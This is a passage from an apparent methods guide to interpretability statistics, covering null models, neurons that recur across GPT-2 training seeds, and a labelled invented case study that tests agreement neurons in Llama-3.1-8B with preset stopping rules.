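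The best null models differ from the trained network only in the claimed mechanism. *PhysSAE* used five untrained networks as well as networks trained on other equations, and required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of the combined set. To test a finding about subject-verb agreement, a researcher could train a small model on text in which "is" and "are" have been randomly swapped. The model would learn nearly everything else about English, including which nouns are plural, but the text would not teach it to match these verbs to their subjects. This is too expensive for large models, where an early checkpoint may be the closest substitute.

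Researchers can also combine several nulls into one test. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) takes the 95th percentile of each null and compares the observed result with the highest of these values. Many signals that passed the weaker controls disappeared under the stronger ones.

The result of a test against random networks can also depend on the data. Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image determine a classifier's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested them by randomising the classifier's weights, all at once or layer by layer, and some methods, including guided backpropagation, failed because they still produced much the same map. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed to remove confounding factors. Failing the test on one dataset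 therefore doesn't show that a method is unreliable on all data.

Random networks are little use for testing claims about intervention, because they can't do the task. A random layer has almost no effect on agreement, so the faithfulness of its neurons is meaningless. Other neurons or rotated coordinates within the trained model are a better comparison.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

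Researchers can also test a finding by looking for it in a model trained again from a different random start. They have to match neurons by what the neurons do, not by their number, because training could have put the same function in any position in the layer.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and gave each neuron a score called excess correlation:

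average over the other models of (best correlation with any neuron − best correlation with any rotated coordinate)

The second term is a rotation test, so a match that arbitrary directions would also produce does not raise a neuron's score. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) scored above 0.5, compared with 4.16 percent in GPT-2 Small. Many of these neurons had clear interpretations, such as a letter of the alphabet, a comma in the previous position, or plural forms.

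The share of neurons counted as recurring depends heavily on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search in GPT-2 Small at three stages of training. At the last stage, 11.3 percent of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7 percent passed 0.5, and 2.4 percent passed 0.6. More than 80 percent of the neurons that recurred at one stage still did at the next.

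Nandan and colleagues also report that setting the recurring neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the others. This is surprising because the others make up about 94 percent of the neurons, and it needs independent confirmation. Gurnee and colleagues had found that recurring neurons tend to have large weight norms, which may explain part of the difference.

Comparisons between model sizes are also uncertain. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the rotated baseline, which is subtracted from each neuron's best match, may grow with model size. A neuron with a best match of 0.70 passes if the baseline is 0.15 but fails if it is 0.25, so larger models could appear to have fewer recurring neurons even if their matches were just as good.

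The score can be low even when the other models have the same function. Suppose one model has a neuron that fires on all plural nouns, which make up 4 percent of tokens, and another has four neurons that each fire on a different quarter of them. Each of the four correlates at only 0.49 with the first neuron, so none passes, even though together they match it perfectly.

Models can also do the same task with different parts. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied ten training runs of Pythia-160M on a task in which the model must work out who receives an object. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose outputs, when copied from another prompt, make the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 90 percent of the time. All ten runs were 91 to 99 percent accurate on the task. Two runs needed one head, four runs needed two heads,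 and three runs needed three heads. In the last run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

Even within one run, the result changed greatly during training. From step 20,000 to the end, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent.

These results concern attention heads, but the point also applies to neurons. If neuron 700 encodes grammatical number in this model, failing to find a similar neuron in another training run doesn't refute that, because the claim is about one set of weights. The failure would refute the broader claim that models of this kind always develop such a neuron. Finding a similar neuron in several runs also doesn't prove that a model uses it, since two networks trained on the same text could both learn to encode something that neither needs for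 the task.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small models trained from different seeds and found very similar large-scale structure, with some differences in how it developed. A claim about a layer or a type of neuron may therefore recur across training runs more often than one about a particular neuron.

### A study worked from start to finish

A researcher can combine these tests if each has a stopping rule set in advance. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) runs its controls in sequence, each testing a different alternative explanation, and doesn't require the remaining controls once a claim fails. He et al. went further and registered 224 claims about circuits, along with the resources they expected testing to require, before the first live test.

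In an invented study of Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher tests the claim that at most 50 neurons in one layer account for more than half of that layer's effect on subject-verb agreement. The researcher writes 60 sentence templates with 20 singular-plural pairs each and divides them into sets A, B and C, so that no template or noun appears in more than one set. All intervals are 95 percent intervals computed by resampling whole templates.

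| Step | Result that ends the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the layer on set A | No layer's interval lies entirely above 1 logit | Layer 21: 1.7 logits (1.3 to 2.1) |
| 2. Choose the neurons on set B | A faithfulness of 0.7 takes more than 50 neurons | 18 neurons |
| 3. Test them on set C | The interval for faithfulness reaches 0.5 or lower | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) |
| 4. Compare with 999 random sets on set C | 50 or more do at least as well | None; the highest is 0.12 |
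| 5. Compare with 20 rotated bases | Any of them does at least as well | None; the highest is 0.09 |
| 6. Test on sentences from novels | The interval for faithfulness reaches 0.5 or lower | 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) |

In step 1, the researcher sets each layer's MLP output to its mean and measures how far the preference for the correct verb falls. Layer 21 has the largest drop, 1.7 logits, but this is probably an overestimate because it is the highest of 32 measurements. If no layer had passed, the researcher would have had no reason to look for neurons.

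In step 2, the researcher ranks the layer's neurons by estimated effect, patches the top 200, and restores them in order of measured effect until faithfulness reaches 0.7. If reaching 0.7 had taken 3,000 neurons, the researcher would have dropped the claim at this step.

The list of 18 neurons is now final. On set C, the layer's effect is 1.5 logits, and restoring only those neurons recovers 0.96 of them, a faithfulness of 0.64. The fall from 0.7 reflects the usual selection bias, which can be serious. In the Pythia runs, He and colleagues tested 855 false claims that a smaller set of heads was enough, and 151 of them passed when judged by the search's own estimates.

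The rule uses the whole interval because an estimate just above a threshold is weak evidence. He and colleagues found that when a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts still supported it 38 percent of the time. The number of tests required grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so halving that distance quadruples the number.

Each random set in step 4 has 18 neurons from layer 21 with weight norms and activations similar to those of the selected neurons. None matches the selected set, so the p-value is 1/1,000. In step 5, the researcher repeats the selection on set B for each rotated basis, so that the rotated coordinates have the same chance of being chosen as the neurons had. With 20 rotations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the researcher would have to drop the claim about neurons if even one rotated basis succeeded.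 The result about the layer would still hold, but the researcher would have no reason to call the units neurons.

The study doesn't include a random-weight network because such a network has no agreement to explain. If the researcher also wanted to claim that training had produced plural detectors, they would need to test the labels against a random-weight network.

The claim as stated fails at step 6. In the novels, the 18 neurons carry well under half of the layer's effect, so they don't explain agreement in general. The narrower claim about sentences like the templates still stands. The researcher may notice that the neurons carry more of the effect in the novels' shorter sentences and suspect that other neurons take over when the verb is far from its subject. The researcher would need new sentences to test that idea, because it came from looking at the novels.
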